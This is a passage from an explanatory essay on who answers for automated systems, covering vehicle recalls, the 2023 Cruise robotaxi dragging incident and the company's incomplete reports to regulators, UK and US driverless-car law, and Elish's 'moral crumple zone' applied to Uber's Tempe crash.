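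A recall is weaker than an airworthiness directive because US federal law doesn't stop private owners from driving an unrepaired car. This matters less for robotaxis, since a single company controls each fleet.

NHTSA also uses informal pressure. In a July 2026 letter about driverless cars obstructing emergency workers, it told developers to bring solutions to a meeting but set no standard. Fischer describes a bill in Congress that would add enforceable duties, including a hotline that companies must answer within 30 seconds.

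The NTSB routinely investigates civil aircraft accidents but only a few road crashes, usually chosen for their wider lessons. It can't order a recall, and carmakers don't have to answer its recommendations. In February 2020, its chairman complained that Tesla had not formally responded to recommendations from 2017.

### What Cruise told its regulators

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against a red light. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

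Cruise later released an engineering firm's explanation. The software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so it pulled over, as programmed, instead of staying put. A mapping error also kept it from recognising that the car was already in the outermost lane. The woman survived with serious injuries, and Cruise paid her $8 million, according to SFist (2024).

The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the fullest account of what came next, in a report that Cruise (2024) made public. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director posted in an internal chat that the car had moved with the woman underneath. By the time Cruise briefed officials later that day, more than 100 employees had been told.

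Cruise had a 45-second video that showed the dragging. Its staff planned to play the video and let it "speak for itself", so they didn't mention the dragging unless someone asked.

| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them on 3 October | When they received or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman | Cruise didn't show it to them |
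| NHTSA | A summary without the dragging, and a video that kept freezing | That afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | A summary without the dragging, and a video whose contents are in dispute | 13 October, for certain |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that left out the dragging | 19 October |
| San Francisco police, fire and transport officials | The full video, played several times | 3 October |

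The city officials had a working connection and noticed the second movement at once. One asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff confirmed that it was. So the video was clear enough when it played properly. The staff who briefed NHTSA knew it hadn't played properly for the agency, but they still didn't describe what was missing.

Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse. NHTSA's form required details from before, during and after the crash, but the first report, sent that afternoon, left out the dragging. The paralegal who drafted it said he didn't know about the dragging, but one of the lawyers who had to approve the draft did. Notes from a meeting that morning record her view that it was the "biggest issue". The ten-day report said there were no updates. Cruise disclosed the dragging only in its third report, after consulting General Motors.

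Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no proof that employees had meant to mislead anyone. But Cruise and General Motors were its clients, it interviewed no regulators, and it couldn't confirm which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to a more serious offence, providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A company may accept such a charge partly to avoid a trial, but its admission is stronger evidence than a favourable finding by its own lawyers.

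Cruise's fines were small, totaling about $2.1 million. It paid $500,000 under its agreement with federal prosecutors, who can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms within three years, and $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA. The California Public Utilities Commission questioned Cruise's offer of $75,000, and the company eventually paid the maximum of $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) broke down as $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information.

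Losing permission to operate damaged Cruise far more. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing the car's behaviour and the omission. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 cars for a software update, as Newsday reported. Its chief executive left, and nine other people departed over the company's response. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited the cost and growing competition, so the crash was probably not the only reason.

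Cruise's first two written reports left out the dragging, which NHTSA discovered by watching the video it had requested. A right to the raw recordings is therefore a better safeguard than a longer form. The 2025 amendment would have given Cruise five days to write its first report, but the report Cruise wrote after ten days still left out the dragging. The amendment also removed the scheduled 30-day update, in which Cruise finally reported the dragging.

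No independent body produced a full public account. Cruise did not list the NTSB among the agencies investigating, and SFist reported that state regulators had rejected calls for an independent inquiry.

### At borders: nobody has to publish the errors

Passport gates have no equivalent of Annex 13. No international rule appears to require a border authority to publish how often its gates match the wrong person, or to have an independent agency investigate these errors. In the EU, eu-LISA must measure the matching errors of the Entry/Exit System, but that duty does not in itself require it to publish them.

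Britain's chief inspector of borders comes closest to an outside investigator, but he inspects the whole service rather than individual errors, and the Home Secretary publishes his reports. A traveller can complain to a data protection authority, but only after learning that something went wrong. The EU AI Act will require companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, including breaches of fundamental rights, but ordinary passport gates appear to fall outside that category.

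### Who answers for the machine?

International rules make the pilot in command responsible for how the aircraft is operated, even when another person or the autopilot is handling the controls. A ship's master has a similar duty, even when the MASS Code allows the master to work ashore. That code uses the word "agent" for a person or program responsible for performing or supervising a control action, but this only describes who or what does the task, and a program can't pay damages or lose a licence.

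The person in command doesn't usually pay the victims. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline must compensate an injured passenger for proven losses up to roughly $200,000 even if nobody was at fault. At a passport gate, the border authority is responsible for the decision, and the software supplier is accountable to the authority under its contract.

Traffic laws were written for cars with drivers. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because it had no driver. From July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, allows police to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. The notice carries no fine, but it goes to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit. Texas instead treats the owner of the driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic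 law, so Waymo has received citations in Austin.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every approved self-driving car must have an authorised company that is responsible for how it drives. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the person in the driver's seat has not committed an offence. The company isn't convicted either, but the regulator can fine it, order changes or withdraw the car's authorisation. The person remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts, and becomes responsible for the driving again once the time allowed by a takeover request runs out.

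Two other parts of the act would have been useful in the Cruise case. The act makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, as in aviation. But the British government doesn't plan to have the whole system working until the second half of 2027.

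### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. She compared the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the company that made it. She based this on several well-known accidents, including Air France 447, and their press coverage, which can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

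In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime over the death in Tempe. The following year, a grand jury indicted the car's operator for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The outcome fits the first half of Elish's claim, because the only person convicted was the one in the driver's seat. Uber had left her as the last safeguard against its software's mistakes. The company suffered commercially and settled with the victim's family, but no court found it guilty of a crime.

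The safety driver had some control over the car but no say in how Uber designed her work. She could steer and brake, and in the NTSB's view she would probably have had time to do so if she had been watching the road, which was her whole job. Research on vigilance suggests, however, that many people would have done that job badly after dozens of uneventful trips. It was reasonable to hold her responsible for looking away, but it is much harder to justify holding nobody criminally responsible for relying on her never to do so.

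Sometimes the company is held responsible rather than the person closest to the failure. The Cruise car had nobody in the driver's seat, and the person closest to the false report was a paralegal, but prosecutors charged the company. The UK act would similarly protect people in authorised cars. A test car like Uber's has no such authorisation, so its safety driver could still be prosecuted.
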